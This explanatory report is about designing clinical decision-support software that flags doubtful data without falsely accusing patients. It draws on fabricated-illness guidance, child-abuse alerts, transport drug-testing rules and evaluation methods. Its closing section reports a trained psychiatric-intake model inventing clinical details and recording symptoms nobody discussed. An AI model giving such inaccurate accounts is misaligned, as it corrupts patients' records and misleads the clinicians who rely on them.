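*Fabricated or induced illness* (FII) is when a parent's efforts to convince doctors that a child is ill, or more ill than they are, harm the child or very probably will. Parents may do this without intending to deceive. In a 2018 RCPCH survey, 216 paediatricians described mostly mistaken reports and avoidance by carers, with only a few cases of falsified records or deliberately induced illness.

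Independent observation determines whether a case moves from the second term to the third. The consultant in charge asks every clinician involved what they saw themselves and what someone told them. The consultant also traces each diagnosis to the person who made it, and may admit the child to hospital so that nurses can observe eating, sleep, pain and movement. Someone who doesn't treat the child then chairs a meeting of the professionals to agree on the child's state of health. They may conclude that a verified illness explains all the signs. If concerns remain, they offer the family a plan to get the child back to school and ordinary life. They refer the family to social services if the plan fails or the parents reject it, or earlier if the harm is serious.

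Doctors follow a separate path when a child may be in immediate danger, for instance because someone has tampered with a specimen or test results suggest poisoning. They contact the police and social services urgently, secure items such as feeding bottles and blood samples, and don't tell the parents first if doing so could increase the danger. Even then, the sample wording for the child's record describes symptoms "reported but not independently observed" and a potential for serious harm, without mentioning the parent's motive.

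Suppose a child who has never been prescribed insulin has very low blood sugar, high insulin and almost no C-peptide, a substance the body releases along with its own insulin. That pattern suggests the insulin came from outside the body. A notice from the software could give these results and mention a medication error as one possible explanation, but it should go straight to the doctor responsible for child protection, with an instruction to keep the sample. Staff should treat and protect the child without waiting for an explanation.

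### The critics and the College's reply

The guidance has been in use for more than five years, but its alerting signs may still be untested. Cerebra (2023), a report from a charity for children with brain conditions, quotes Glaser and Davis, whose papers the College cites, acknowledging in 2019 that the signs had "not been tested prospectively for specificity and sensitivity". Without those figures, nobody can calculate how many of the families with such signs are harming a child.

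*Fabricated or Induced Illness and Perplexing Presentations*, a 2022 guide for British social workers by Long, Eaton and colleagues, argues that the signs of fabricated illness will cast suspicion on many innocent families. Its examples include children with rare or undiagnosed diseases and children with disputed conditions such as PANDAS, in which psychiatric symptoms are thought to follow an infection. Autistic parents may also seem demanding when they are trying to get an accurate assessment. The guide quotes an account of a widower who repeatedly took his four-year-old son to the doctor with vomiting and stomach pain. The doctor referred the father to social services, and professionals thought he was inventing the symptoms out of grief until the boy nearly died of a twisted bowel.

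The guide also points to a conflict with draft advice on chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS) from NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England. NICE says that missing school, disagreeing with a treatment plan and having a parent speak for the child, among other things, are not necessarily signs of abuse in children with this illness. But school absence and parents who speak for their children are both on RCPCH's list of alerting signs.

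In July 2024, researchers and charities asked the College to withdraw the guidance immediately, in an open letter published by Cerebra (2024). They cited a survey of families, summarised in Cerebra's *RCPCH refuses to withdraw its 2021 Fabricated or induced illness (FII) guidance* (2024). In 387 responses, 84% of allegations led to no further action or were abandoned, and half had followed a complaint by the parent about a public body. Disabled parents were four times as likely as others to face an allegation. People who feel wrongly accused have more reason to answer such a survey, and an abandoned allegation isn't always false, so 84% is not a reliable error rate. But the link with complaints is worrying because complaining is itself an alerting sign, and an honest parent whose child isn't getting better has good reason to complain.

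Critics also dispute how dangerous FII is. Andy Bilson, a retired professor of social work who signed the letter, found no deaths caused by it in English reviews of serious child protection cases published from 2010 to 2021, according to the University of Lancashire. Such reviews don't include deaths that nobody recognised as abuse.

The College refused to withdraw the guidance. According to Learning Disability Today's *RCPCH refuse to withdraw ‘discriminatory’ guidance on fabricated or induced illness*, the College said that readers should take the guidance as a whole, that it had consulted widely on the limited evidence available, and that it had considered the risk of discrimination. It planned to review the evidence in winter 2024. Local procedures, including one that the Rotherham Safeguarding Children Partnership updated in June 2026, still rely on the 2021 text.

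The first part of the reply is partly right, because a doctor who follows the whole document looks for illness before drawing conclusions about the parents. But the terms undermine this care. "Fabricated" implies a lie, while the College's definition includes parents who sincerely believe their child is ill. Participants in a consultation at St George's House (2025) objected that the same term can cover an anxious parent and one who is likely to kill a child. "Perplexing presentation" sounds neutral, but its definition refers to signs of possible FII, so a parent who looks it up will find the accusation. *Fabricated or induced illness* (Bilson and Drayak, 2025) criticises the FII label as vague and harmful.

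Designers can adopt the distinction between "reported" and "observed", the assessment before any conclusion, and the separate path for danger. They shouldn't use complaints or requests for a second opinion as triggers. Worried, honest parents also complain and ask for second opinions, so these behaviours may have a likelihood ratio close to 1 for falsification.

### Alerts for suspected child abuse

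Some US hospitals already use decision support in cases where a carer's account of an injury may be false. *Disseminating child abuse clinical decision support among commercial electronic health records* (Feldstein, Barata and colleagues, 2023) reports on child abuse alerts in emergency departments at two health systems, the University of Wisconsin and Northwell Health in New York. Nurses answered screening questions about each child, including whether the family had delayed seeking care and whether the account was inconsistent with the injury. A "yes" to any question triggered the alert, as did certain reasons for the visit, certain X-ray orders and, at Wisconsin, diagnosis codes. The alert notified the clinician in charge, led to a list of recommended tests and helped with reporting to child protective services.

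At Wisconsin, 3.5% of children triggered the alert. The share of children reported to protective services rose from 0.6% in the ten months before the launch to 0.9% in the year after it. Feldstein and colleagues had no comparison hospital and didn't follow up the reports, so the increase could reflect more abuse found, more innocent families reported, or both. Staff reported 17% of the children who triggered the alert. Children with public insurance triggered the alert more often than those with private insurance.

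Clinical practice changed less. The share of cases in which clinicians fully followed national guidelines on testing for abuse, or had good reason not to test, fell from 80% to 75% at Wisconsin and rose from 33% to 50% at Northwell, but neither change was statistically significant. In a survey after the launch, 81% of respondents at Wisconsin wanted to keep the system, compared with 3% at Northwell. Northwell's software couldn't show the alert until a clinician started writing the note, which was often too late to affect the examination. Most clinicians there also disagreed with the recommended tests.

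Even a well-established alert can go unnoticed. Peterson, Yealy and colleagues (2024, *Barriers to Adoption of a Child-Abuse Clinical Decision Support System*) surveyed clinicians in 19 emergency departments of a Pittsburgh network about three years after the network introduced a child-abuse alert. Of the 71 who gave usable answers, 38% didn't recall seeing the alert, and 69% didn't know that a lightbulb beside a child's name meant the child had triggered it. But of the 44 who remembered an alert, 30 said they always talked to the child's nurse about it, and most of the others said they sometimes did. Nearly four in five respondents said the system made them more aware of possible abuse.

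More awareness can also increase false suspicion. Peterson and colleagues described a 13-day-old baby with a bleed in the white of the eye that staff had recorded at birth. The baby didn't need an abuse evaluation, but 26 of the 71 clinicians said it did. An alert that showed the birth record beside the new finding would have given them the innocent explanation.

A prototype from Yale comes closer to following the wording rule. *Developing and Testing the Usability of a Novel Child Abuse Clinical Decision* (Thomas, Asnes and colleagues, 2024) describes software that searches the notes of doctors, nurses and social workers for injuries that can indicate abuse in babies under one. A small card displays "high-risk injury" and the words that triggered it. A larger panel suggests asking how the injury happened, who was present and whether a child of that age could have moved in the way described.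 Doctors and nurses see different versions, and the next clinician sees what the previous one did.

The first version of the alert also asked clinicians to choose a statement about how likely abuse was. Some of those who tried it wanted this question removed, partly because a recorded disagreement with a colleague could have legal consequences. The 24 clinicians in the study liked seeing what had triggered the alert, because they could check whether the software had interpreted their notes correctly. But they used only a mock record, so the study can't show whether the alert helps detect more abuse or leads to fewer accusations against innocent families.

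### Who should see a flag

Patients should normally be able to see a flag about their own data, in the same words the clinician sees. In the United States, the federal Cures Act has required providers to release electronic records promptly to patients and their guardians since 2021, with exceptions for cases such as preventing harm. In a survey of 22,959 patients who had read their notes, 10.5% had felt judged or offended by something in them (Fernández et al., *Words Matter*, 2021). British parents can also request a child's records, and RCPCH observes that such requests are easier to handle when doctors have been open from the start.

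Sharing notes can be dangerous when the reader is the person causing harm. One clinician told Thomas and colleagues that a violent husband could learn from the notes that staff had contacted child protection, which might put the mother and child at risk. The researchers added a reminder to consider "unsharing" the note. This is a weak safeguard in a busy emergency department, because a single clinician who misses the reminder exposes the concern. The software would be safer if it withheld alerts about possible abuse from carers' accounts until a child protection specialist had reviewed them. The specialist should record the reason for any longer restriction and set a date to reconsider it.

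The same precaution applies to adults whose relatives can log in to their records. If an older woman's pain medicine keeps running out early, her son may be taking it. She should be able to see the flag in private, but it shouldn't appear when he logs in. Staff also need to think about who can see the screen. Nurses in the Yale study often wrote notes near patients and welcomed a prompt to find somewhere private. An unlabelled symbol such as Pittsburgh's lightbulb protects privacy, but it only helps if staff know what it means.

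Clinicians disagree about how widely to share a concern within a hospital. In the Yale study, 7 of the 13 clinicians who gave a view wanted only the team treating the child to receive the alert. RCPCH favours a single record that the whole health team can read, because a colleague who doesn't know about a danger may send the child home to it. The right choice depends on the harm. If a child may have been poisoned, every clinician treating the child needs to know, but a question about lost tablets concerns only the prescriber and the pharmacist. Receptionists and billing staff don't need to know about either concern.

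### Dating, closing and copying

A flag needs the dates of both conflicting facts, the name of the person responsible for the next check and an expiry date. The opioid flag might expire after 14 days. If nobody has found an explanation by then, the software should close it as "unexplained" and remove it from the working record, because an unconfirmed doubt is of little use to the next doctor. Concerns about a child's safety, however, should stay open until a specialist closes them, because the child may still be in danger when a deadline passes.

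The person who closes a flag records the outcome, for example "typing error, corrected" or "pharmacy confirms nobody collected the bag". They also need to correct the source record, because the software will raise the same flag next month if the pharmacy's database still shows the tablets as dispensed. Any clinic or hospital that received the flag should receive the outcome too.

When clinicians copy text from earlier notes, a doubt can stay in the record after someone has resolved it. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp et al., 2022) found that about half of the text in one US health system's notes duplicated earlier notes about the same patient. RCPCH warns that doctors who keep repeating unverified diagnoses in letters perpetuate a false picture of a child's health, and an unverified suspicion can spread in the same way.

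The software should store each flag as a separate item and put only a link to it in the note. Anyone who follows the link, even from a copied note, sees the current status. If a clinician has to mention the doubt in the note itself, one dated sentence with the outcome is enough. Language models that summarise records shouldn't receive closed flags, because they could report a resolved question as "previous concerns".

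Closed flags belong in an audit log with restricted access. Investigators may need them to find a vendor whose readings trigger the same flag in hundreds of patients. But the software shouldn't show a doctor that a patient has had "three previous flags", because a rare disease can trigger the same check every month, and the repeated flags are then no better evidence of dishonesty than the first one.

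## Protecting honest people from false accusations

Careful wording limits the harm of a mistaken flag, but an honest person also needs a way to get it overturned. US transport regulators treated a laboratory value as proof of cheating for several years, then gradually created a way to overturn such findings.

### The rule on "substituted" urine

US pilots, flight attendants, lorry drivers and others in safety-critical transport jobs must give urine samples for drug tests. Some people hand in another liquid, so laboratories check whether the sample could be urine. They measure its creatinine, which the kidneys pass from the blood into urine, and its specific gravity, which is its density compared with water.

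In September 1998, the health department told laboratories to report a sample as "substituted" if its creatinine was 5 mg/dL or less and its specific gravity was at most 1.001 or at least 1.020. The same day, the transport department told medical review officers, the physicians who review results before employers receive them, to treat every such report as a refusal to take the test. It gave them no procedure for questioning the laboratory, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2007). A refusal usually had the same consequences as a positive test.

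Delta Air Lines dismissed a pilot and four flight attendants over such reports, according to Occupational Health Management's *Delta’s drug-testing problems raise questions about validity testing*. Their unions accused the laboratory, LabOne, of using improper procedures and falsifying documents. Delta reinstated all five and said it would move its testing elsewhere. Federal officials surveyed all 65 certified laboratories. But LabOne stood by the pilot's result, a creatinine of 0 and a specific gravity of 1.000, the same as water. That sample would count as substituted under every later version of the rule, so the pilot's case isn't evidence that honest people can produce such urine.

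In 2000, the Department of Transportation concluded from government studies that an honest person was very unlikely to fall below the creatinine limit. Better evidence came after the department began letting workers argue their case to the medical review officer in 2001. A few then proved their honesty by producing low-creatinine urine for an independent physician, according to the department's *Procedures for Transportation Workplace Drug and Alcohol Testing Programs* (2003). Most of the cases that reached the department had creatinine values between 4.1 and 4.9. At a conference in Tampa in February 2003, toxicologists, kidney specialists and officials generally agreed that the limit should be lowered.

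Saying that an honest person is "very unlikely" to fail is a weak defence of a test that millions of people take. The department expected about 2,000 samples a year to meet the old criteria. If four million tests are done each year and one honest worker in 20,000 naturally produces urine that meets those criteria, 200 honest people would be reported, a tenth of the total. A small study would not detect a rate that low. Even if none of 60 volunteers produced such urine, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%.

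In May 2003, the department limited the label "substituted" to specimens with creatinine below 2 mg/dL. It told medical review officers to report specimens with creatinine from 2 to 5 mg/dL as "dilute" and order an immediate second collection under direct observation. It accepted that this might slightly increase evasion for a time, but judged that avoiding unfair findings mattered more.

### Two departments, one reading

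The health department adopted the same limit for federal employees but rejected the observed retest. One commenter had claimed that about half of the second samples from people in the 2–5 range tested positive for drugs. SAMHSA, the department's substance abuse agency, replied in its *Mandatory Guidelines for Federal Workplace Drug Testing Programs* (2005) that this claim came from one medical review officer, who hadn't said how many people were retested or why. The agency considered a dilute sample valid if it contained no drugs and showed no other sign of tampering.

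The transport department kept the retest in its final rule (Federal Register, 2008). It cited public safety and one commenter's data, in which a significant number of observed retests were not negative. It didn't give the rate, so outsiders can't check which department was right. Both positions could be reasonable if a missed drug user does more harm in a cockpit than in an office.

In 2007, nine years after some of the tests, the transport department also offered "in the interest of fairness" to reconsider refusals from September 1998 to May 2003 if the creatinine had been between 2 and 5. Workers had to supply either medical evidence that they could produce such urine naturally or a later official test that showed it. If they succeeded, their employer had to stop passing the old result to other transport employers.

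### The rule at the end of 2026

Under the Department of Transportation's *DOT Rule 49 CFR Part 40 Section 40.88*, a urine sample now counts as substituted only if its creatinine is below 2 mg/dL and its specific gravity is either at most 1.0010 or at least 1.0200. Both findings must hold in an initial and a confirmatory test, on separate portions of the sample. A sample counts as dilute if its creatinine is at least 2 mg/dL but below 20 mg/dL and its specific gravity is between 1.0010 and 1.0030.

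A sample with a creatinine of 4.5 and a specific gravity of 1.001 now fits neither of these definitions, although the 2003 notice used it as its example of a result that laboratories should spell out. The 2008 rule lists inconsistent creatinine and specific gravity among the reasons for calling a sample "invalid". A worker with an invalid sample is not found to have cheated, but must take an observed retest unless they have an adequate medical explanation.

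The Department of Transportation's *DOT Rule 49 CFR Part 40 Section 40.197* still requires an observed retest for dilute samples with creatinine between 2 and 5 mg/dL. Above 5 mg/dL, employers may order an unobserved retest, but they must announce their policy in advance and treat all employees the same, so managers cannot retest only the people who seem suspicious.

If a worker's urine creatinine is below 2 mg/dL, the burden of proof is on the worker. The Department of Transportation's *DOT Rule 49 CFR Part 40 Section 40.145* requires the medical review officer to treat the laboratory's report like a confirmed positive drug test. A diagnosis alone isn't enough to explain the result. FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 49. Transportation § 49.40.145* requires the worker to show that the condition actually produces creatinine that low. If the officer accepts the explanation, the officer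 cancels the test. The department wrote in 2008 that there were "virtually no medical explanations" for such results.

The rules may change again. The Department of Transportation's *Procedures for Transportation Workplace Drug and Alcohol Testing Programs* (2025) proposed aligning some of them with newer health department guidelines. In September 2026, the department asked for comments on a petition for more medical review when health conditions affect urine tests (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *USDOT seeks public input on proposed changes to drug-testing procedures*).

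### Six safeguards in clinical software

Drug testing and clinical decision support differ in purpose, but each of the rule's main safeguards has a counterpart.

| Safeguard | Drug testing | Decision support |
|---|---|---|
| Graded labels | "Dilute" is separate from "substituted" | "Unconfirmed" is separate from "contradicted by the laboratory's file" |
| Measured value beside the label | Creatinine 4.5 mg/dL, specific gravity 1.001 | Creatinine 2.9 in the hospital's entry, 0.9 in the laboratory's file |
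| Human reviewer | A trained physician who can void the test | A clinician who can overrule the flag and gains nothing from the outcome |
| Second sample | Another laboratory tests the other half of the sample, or the worker gives a new one | Another laboratory retests the stored tube, or a nurse repeats the measurement |
| Chance to explain | The worker gives medical evidence | The patient, hospital or vendor sees both conflicting facts and replies before anyone imposes a penalty |
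| Cancellation | The physician voids the test | The software withdraws the flag everywhere it sent it |

The measured value is needed for later corrections as well as for the first review. When the transport department reopened old cases, it needed the original creatinine figures to know which workers qualified. Decision support should log the value, threshold and software version behind each flag. If the threshold turns out to be too strict, the operator can then find the people who were wrongly flagged.

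A second measurement can also cross a threshold by chance. The 2003 notice gives the example of a sample that measures 1.9 in one laboratory and 2.3 in another. The department told medical review officers to report such a sample as dilute, which gives the worker the benefit of the doubt. Software can do the same when two laboratories report different values close to a threshold.

Reviewers also need training. US federal regulations (eCFR) require medical review officers to study how to interpret drug and validity tests and then pass an examination. A doctor who receives a flag about a vendor's readings has probably had no training in how a blood pressure cuff stores them.

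Decision support should not automatically place the burden of proof on the party under suspicion. A renewal service can obtain a pharmacy's collection log more easily than a patient can, so the service should look for the evidence. A monitoring vendor holds its own device logs, so the clinic can reasonably expect the vendor to produce them.

Existing law gives patients some protection against false accusations. Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, patients can ask a provider to amend their records, and the provider normally has 60 days to act. The provider can refuse if it considers the record accurate, but the patient can then add a statement of disagreement. EU data protection law restricts significant decisions made solely by software. Where it permits them on the basis of a contract or consent, people have the right to get human review, give their side and contest the result. Sixty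 days is too long for someone who has run out of morphine, so a prescription renewal service needs its own same-day review.

### When the evidence is a conversation

Most of these safeguards require something measurable, which a patient's account of losing tablets doesn't provide. The software could display a number, such as "78% likely to be false", but that would be a guess that a second laboratory couldn't check by testing the patient.

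Asking a patient the same question again doesn't provide independent evidence, because a liar can repeat a prepared story and an honest person in pain may change the details. A second reviewer can catch a mistranslation or a misread answer in the transcript, but can't tell from it where the tablets are.

People are only slightly better than chance at telling lies from truths. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined studies with more than 24,000 judges, who had no special aids. The judges correctly classified 47% of lies but mistook 39% of truths for lies, so their suspicion has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 (0.47 / 0.39). If 2% of requests are false, a reviewer's suspicion raises the probability that a given request is false to only 2.4%. Most of these experiments used low-stakes lies and strangers, so a doctor who knows the patient might do better. Even so,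 a reviewer helps mainly by finding new facts, for instance by ringing the pharmacy.

Cancelling a suspicion is also harder with a language model, because the suspicion remains among the model's inputs if the same conversation continues. The service should instead start a new session with a summary of the confirmed facts.

### Who is wrongly doubted

Safeguards matter most for groups whose word people already doubt. *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations* (Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey of 222 white medical students and junior doctors. About half thought at least one false claim about biological differences, such as Black people having thicker skin, was possibly true. Those who accepted more of these claims rated a Black patient's pain lower than a white patient's and made less accurate treatment recommendations.

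Clinicians also give less weight to women's reports of pain. *Sex bias in pain management decisions* (Guzikevits et al., 2024) examined emergency department records from Israel and the United States. Doctors prescribed pain relief to women less often than to men, even after adjustment for patients' reported pain scores. That gap could have other causes, but in a separate experiment that varied only the patient's sex, nurses judged the same pain to be less intense when the patient was a woman.

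A uniform threshold can also affect men and women differently. Women have less muscle than men on average, so they tend to produce less creatinine. The commenter who told SAMHSA that half of the second samples were positive added that all of the positives came from men. If that held more widely, a creatinine reading between 2 and 5 would be a much weaker sign of cheating in women. One officer's recollection can't establish this, but designers can check their own data for such a difference.

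The observed retest shows how a safeguard can harm disabled people. Some people can't urinate when others are near, a condition called paruresis or shy bladder. The International Paruresis Association (2022), an advocacy group, told the transport department that the testing rules had harmed hundreds of people it had worked with. Saliva tests would help, and the department approved them in 2023. But employers can't use them until two laboratories are certified, and none had been when the department extended the use of observed urine collection (Federal Register, 2026). Transport companies still couldn't use saliva tests to meet federal requirements in November 2026, according to *Drug-Testing Changes Keep Trucking Waiting* (Lockridge, 2026). A renewal service that offers only a video call as its second check would create a similar problem for patients who are deaf, have trouble speaking or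 have no private room, so it needs an alternative that works from the first day.

Software that judges wording may wrongly flag honest people because of their language. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of seven programs meant to detect AI-written text. On average, they wrongly flagged about 61% of 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers, but few essays by American schoolchildren. The programs treated simple, predictable wording as a sign of machine writing. A model that scores patients' stories for authenticity could make the same mistake with people who have a limited vocabulary, although the study did not examine lies about health.

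People with rare diseases often lack medical records that support their account. A survey of more than 6,500 patients in Europe by Faye and colleagues (2024) found that diagnosis took an average of 4.7 years from the first symptoms, and longer for women. During those years, a check against the medical record would find nothing to confirm what the patient says, and the software should report this as "no comparison possible".

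When a check's error rates differ between groups, so does the chance that a flag is correct. If the invented check passed only 85% of honest requests from people who use an interpreter, instead of 95%, the share of correct flags in that group would fall from about 25% to about 10%. A doctor who knew only the overall figure would trust those flags far too much.

### Testimonial injustice

In *Epistemic Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) calls one form of this problem *testimonial injustice*, which occurs when a listener's prejudice leads them to give a speaker less credibility than they otherwise would. Carel and Kidd (2014) applied the idea to medicine, arguing that ill people are especially vulnerable because others may see them as emotional or unreliable, and because clinicians decide which kinds of evidence count.

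A mistaken doubt is an injustice in Fricker's sense only if it comes from prejudice. If a laboratory file conflicts with a hospital's entry because of a clerical error, a reviewer who questions the entry is not acting from prejudice, but the doubt may harm the patient just as much as a prejudiced one would.

Giorgia Pozzi's *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning* (2023) extends the account to software, using opioid risk scores as the example. A program has no prejudice in the ordinary sense, so Pozzi argues that the injustice arises when clinicians treat the score as a marker of trustworthiness, so that a patient loses credibility before saying anything. The patient usually can't see how the score was produced, and so can't challenge it.

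In a reply from the perspective of psychiatry, George Gillett pointed out that clinicians also disbelieve patients without good reason, and questioned whether an inaccurate clinician is necessarily better than an inaccurate model. He added that software could help patients convey information. These are fair objections to rejecting software altogether. A renewal service that checks every "lost tablets" request against the pharmacy's collection log may treat patients more equally than a receptionist who checks only those who look untidy. But it would lose that advantage if it also used the patient's postcode or past flags to score their credibility. It is safer to check the particular claim without judging the patient's general honesty.

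### What suspicion does to candour

Patients who expect disbelief may say less or stay away. Fear of judgement was the most common reason for withholding information in the survey by Levy and colleagues. Stone (2015), in *Pregnant women and substance use*, interviewed 30 women who had used alcohol or other drugs during a recent pregnancy. Many feared that health workers would identify them and involve the authorities, and some missed appointments or avoided antenatal care for that reason. A policy meant to protect babies can therefore keep their mothers away from care, though interviews with 30 women cannot show how often this happens.

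Haywood and colleagues (2014) found a similar pattern among people with sickle cell disease. Those who reported discrimination in health care were 53% more likely to say they didn't follow medical advice, and lower trust statistically accounted for about half of the difference. The survey can't show which came first, since clinicians may also be less warm toward patients who ignore advice.

A check can do more harm than good if it deters even a small share of honest patients. The hypothetical check catches 160 of the 200 false requests among 10,000. If fear of it stopped 2% of the 9,800 honest patients from asking, 196 people would go without their medicine, and none of them would appear in the service's statistics.

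Checking need not have this effect. Mazze and colleagues found that people with diabetes kept more accurate diaries after they learned that their meters stored every reading. A check doesn't single anyone out if it applies to everyone and the service explains it beforehand. It is an open question whether patients would accept such a check from an AI service as calmly as they accept a meter's memory.

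### The case against too much caution

Protecting the people who supply data can harm others. When a hospital falsifies a creatinine value to get an organ for its patient, the victim is a sicker patient who never learns of it and so can't complain. Every extra review and appeal gives a dishonest hospital more time to obtain the organ.

Undetected falsification also damages trust. Germany had 1,200 deceased organ donors in 2011, before the transplant scandal broke, and 876 in 2013, after it, according to DSO, the national organ procurement organisation. Donations had begun to fall before the scandal, so it can't explain the whole decline, but if it discouraged even some donors, patients with no connection to the manipulated cases died as a result.

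Doctors can be as unequal in whom they trust too much as in whom they trust too little. *Analysis of Missed Cases of Abusive Head Trauma* (Jenny et al., 1999) reviewed 173 young children with head injuries from abuse. Doctors had initially missed the abuse in 54 of them (31%), more often when the child was white and lived with both parents. They gave the benefit of the doubt to the families they found easiest to trust, and 15 of the 54 children were injured again before anyone recognised the abuse.

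These are good reasons to make checks quick, but they don't justify treating a flag as proof. The transport department's compromise still catches people who hand in water, and it requires the contested group to take another test immediately. A transplant programme could likewise protect honest patients' places on the waiting list by keeping candidates at their reported scores while an outside laboratory retests their blood, but require the result before offering a liver.

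The balance is easier to strike with payments. A clinic that doubts three weeks of pulse readings can hold back the fee for those days until the vendor sends the cuff's log. An honest vendor gets paid a little late, and the patient's care continues meanwhile with readings from the clinic's own cuff.

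## Testing the behaviour before and during use

An operator could adopt all of these safeguards and still not know how often its software doubts honest people. Most accuracy tests can't measure this because they treat every input as true. A better test runs the same case several times and changes only how the doubtful input came about.

### One case in five versions

In every version of this example, the transplant candidate's creatinine was 0.9 mg/dL last week.

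| Version | What happened | Hospital's entry | Laboratory's file | Right result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and typical | Nothing changed | 0.9 | 0.9 | Keep the score |
| Honest but unusual | The kidneys failed within days | 2.9 | 2.9 | Raise the score |
| Mistaken | A clerk mistyped 0.9 | 2.9 | 0.9 | Correct the entry |
| Withheld | The kidneys failed and then recovered | 2.9, from Monday | 2.9 on Monday, 1.4 on Thursday | Use Thursday's result |
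| Falsified | Someone made the figure up | 2.9 | 0.9 | Correct the entry |

In every version except the typical one, the software first receives a jump from 0.9 to 2.9, so it should first ask for the laboratory's file. Testers should score that response separately from what the software does once the file arrives. If the software treats the falsified version differently from the honest but unusual one before seeing the file, it is probably reacting to an irrelevant cue, such as a phrase the scriptwriter gave only to liars. Testers can look for such cues by training a simple program on the opening messages alone. If that program can pick out the liars better than chance, the scripts need rewriting.

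The mistaken and falsified versions contain the same figures and have the same correct result. They differ only if the software asks the coordinator to review the entry, because an honest coordinator would correct it and a dishonest one would confirm it. The test should include both versions because a notice that accuses the coordinator would be right only by luck in the falsified version and would accuse an honest person in the mistaken one.

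Matching also makes each case more informative. Luo and colleagues used the same cases in every version of their benchmark and compared the results with McNemar's test, which counts only the cases whose outcome changes. Suppose software is right on both the honest and falsified versions of 70 cases, and wrong on both versions of six. The test ignores those 76 cases because their outcomes did not change. Suppose the software also gets only the honest version right in 20 other cases, and only the falsified version right in four. If falsification had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 0.15% of the time.

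### Why the test needs honest but unusual cases

Suppose the renewal service is choosing between three programs. One treats every request as honest, one refuses any request with a discrepancy, and one runs a check whenever it finds a discrepancy. The check passes 10% of falsified requests and fails 5% of honest ones, as in an earlier example. In the test, every falsified request and every honest but unusual one contains a discrepancy.

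| Program | Score on typical and falsified cases | Score with unusual cases added | Average loss at a 2% base rate | Average loss at a 30% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes everyone | 50% | 67% | 0.40 | 6.0 |
| Refuses every discrepancy | 100% | 67% | 4.90 | 3.5 |
| Checks every discrepancy | 95% | 95% | 0.42 | 1.4 |

If a test leaves out unusual but genuine cases, a program that refuses every input with a discrepancy gets a perfect score. A developer who relied on that test would make the software refuse more inputs with each revision and see only better scores.

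The last two columns estimate the loss per request in real use. They use the earlier values (20 for wrongly trusting, 100 for wrongly disbelieving and 2 for a check) and assume that 5% of honest requests contain a discrepancy. At a 2% base rate, refusing every discrepancy causes about 12 times as much loss as believing everyone. Believing everyone causes about the same loss as checking at that rate, but four times as much at 30%. The raw score from a test in which a third of the cases are falsified doesn't reflect these differences, so operators should weight the results by the mix of cases they expect.

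People who expect impostors can mistake real patients for them. In *On Being Sane in Insane Places* (1973), the psychologist David Rosenhan described warning a hospital that at least one healthy person would try to be admitted as a psychiatric patient within three months. Staff then assessed 193 patients, and for 41 of them, at least one staff member was confident that the patient was an impostor. Rosenhan said he had sent nobody. The journalist Susannah Cahalan later found serious problems with his account of a companion experiment, so these figures may not be reliable either.

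### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | How a poor system could still look good |
|---|---|---|
| Harm-weighted correctness | Average cost of errors and checks, weighted by the setting's own mix of cases | Its maker sets a low cost for disbelieving honest people |
| False accusations | Accusations in honest or mistaken cases, divided by all such cases | The test consists mostly of typical cases |
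| Checks requested | Checks per 100 cases, and the staff hours they take | It never checks anything |
| Useful deferrals | Share of deferrals in which the clinician found a new fact or improved on the default action | It defers only the most obvious cases |
| Wording | Ratings by clinicians and patients who don't know which version they are reading | Its notices are polite but too vague to act on |
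| Group differences | Each of the other measures, calculated for each group of patients | The groups are too small to reveal a difference |

A polite notice still counts as an accusation if the software records the refusal as "suspected misuse". Testers should also report the false accusation rate separately for honest but unusual cases. Ten false accusations in 1,000 honest cases is a rate of 1%, but if all ten were among the 50 unusual cases, the rate for those cases is 20%.

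Testers need to count missed deferrals as well as useful ones. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) tested a model on 256 simulated patients designed to provoke unsafe behaviour. After training, the model underestimated the urgency of acute risks in 12.9% of them, down from 30.5%. Some of the remaining failures occurred because the model didn't ask the questions that would have revealed a concealed crisis. A filter on the model's replies can't catch such a failure, because the replies contain nothing harmful.

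Patients and clinicians should both rate the wording, since they may notice different things. In another part of the same study, 32 psychiatrists played patients and 15 others graded the transcripts. The psychiatrists playing patients said the trained model built rapport in 76% of conversations and the untrained one in 56%. The graders found no significant difference in how well the two models fostered the relationship, but their question was worded differently. To test a flag, testers could ask each rater whether it suggests that someone lied and what the reader should do next. The second question helps identify flags that are inoffensive but too vague to be useful.

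To look for group differences, testers can change only the patient's name, dialect or use of an interpreter and run the case again.

### How many cases are enough

If the true rate of false accusations is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent honest cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

If a system makes no false accusations in n honest cases, the "rule of three" puts the 95% upper limit on its false accusation rate at about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this rule to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). No false accusations in 300 honest cases supports a rate below about 1%, and supporting a rate below 0.1% takes 3,000 cases. Even a few false accusations considerably increase the number of cases needed.

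| False accusations seen | Honest cases needed to support a rate below 1% | Honest cases needed to support a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

The renewal service with 9,800 honest requests would make 98 false accusations at a rate of 1% and about ten at 0.1%.

The formula requires independent cases, so running 30 cases ten times each doesn't produce 300. If m is the number of runs per case and r measures how alike those runs are, from 0 to 1, then

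effective number of cases = number of runs / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With r at 0.5, the 300 runs are worth about 55 cases, and a clean result supports only a rate below about 5.5%.

By this standard, most published medical tests are too small to rule out rare errors. Luo and colleagues did not look for false accusations in their 85 cases, but even if they had and found none, the true rate could still have been 3.5%. Schmidgall and colleagues did count a related error, in which the model invented clinical details or recorded that patients had confirmed or denied symptoms nobody had discussed. This matters for decision support because the software itself is then adding false data to the record. The trained model made this error in one of 60 conversations, so its true rate could be nearly 8%. The untrained model made it in five of 60, but the difference could be due to chance.

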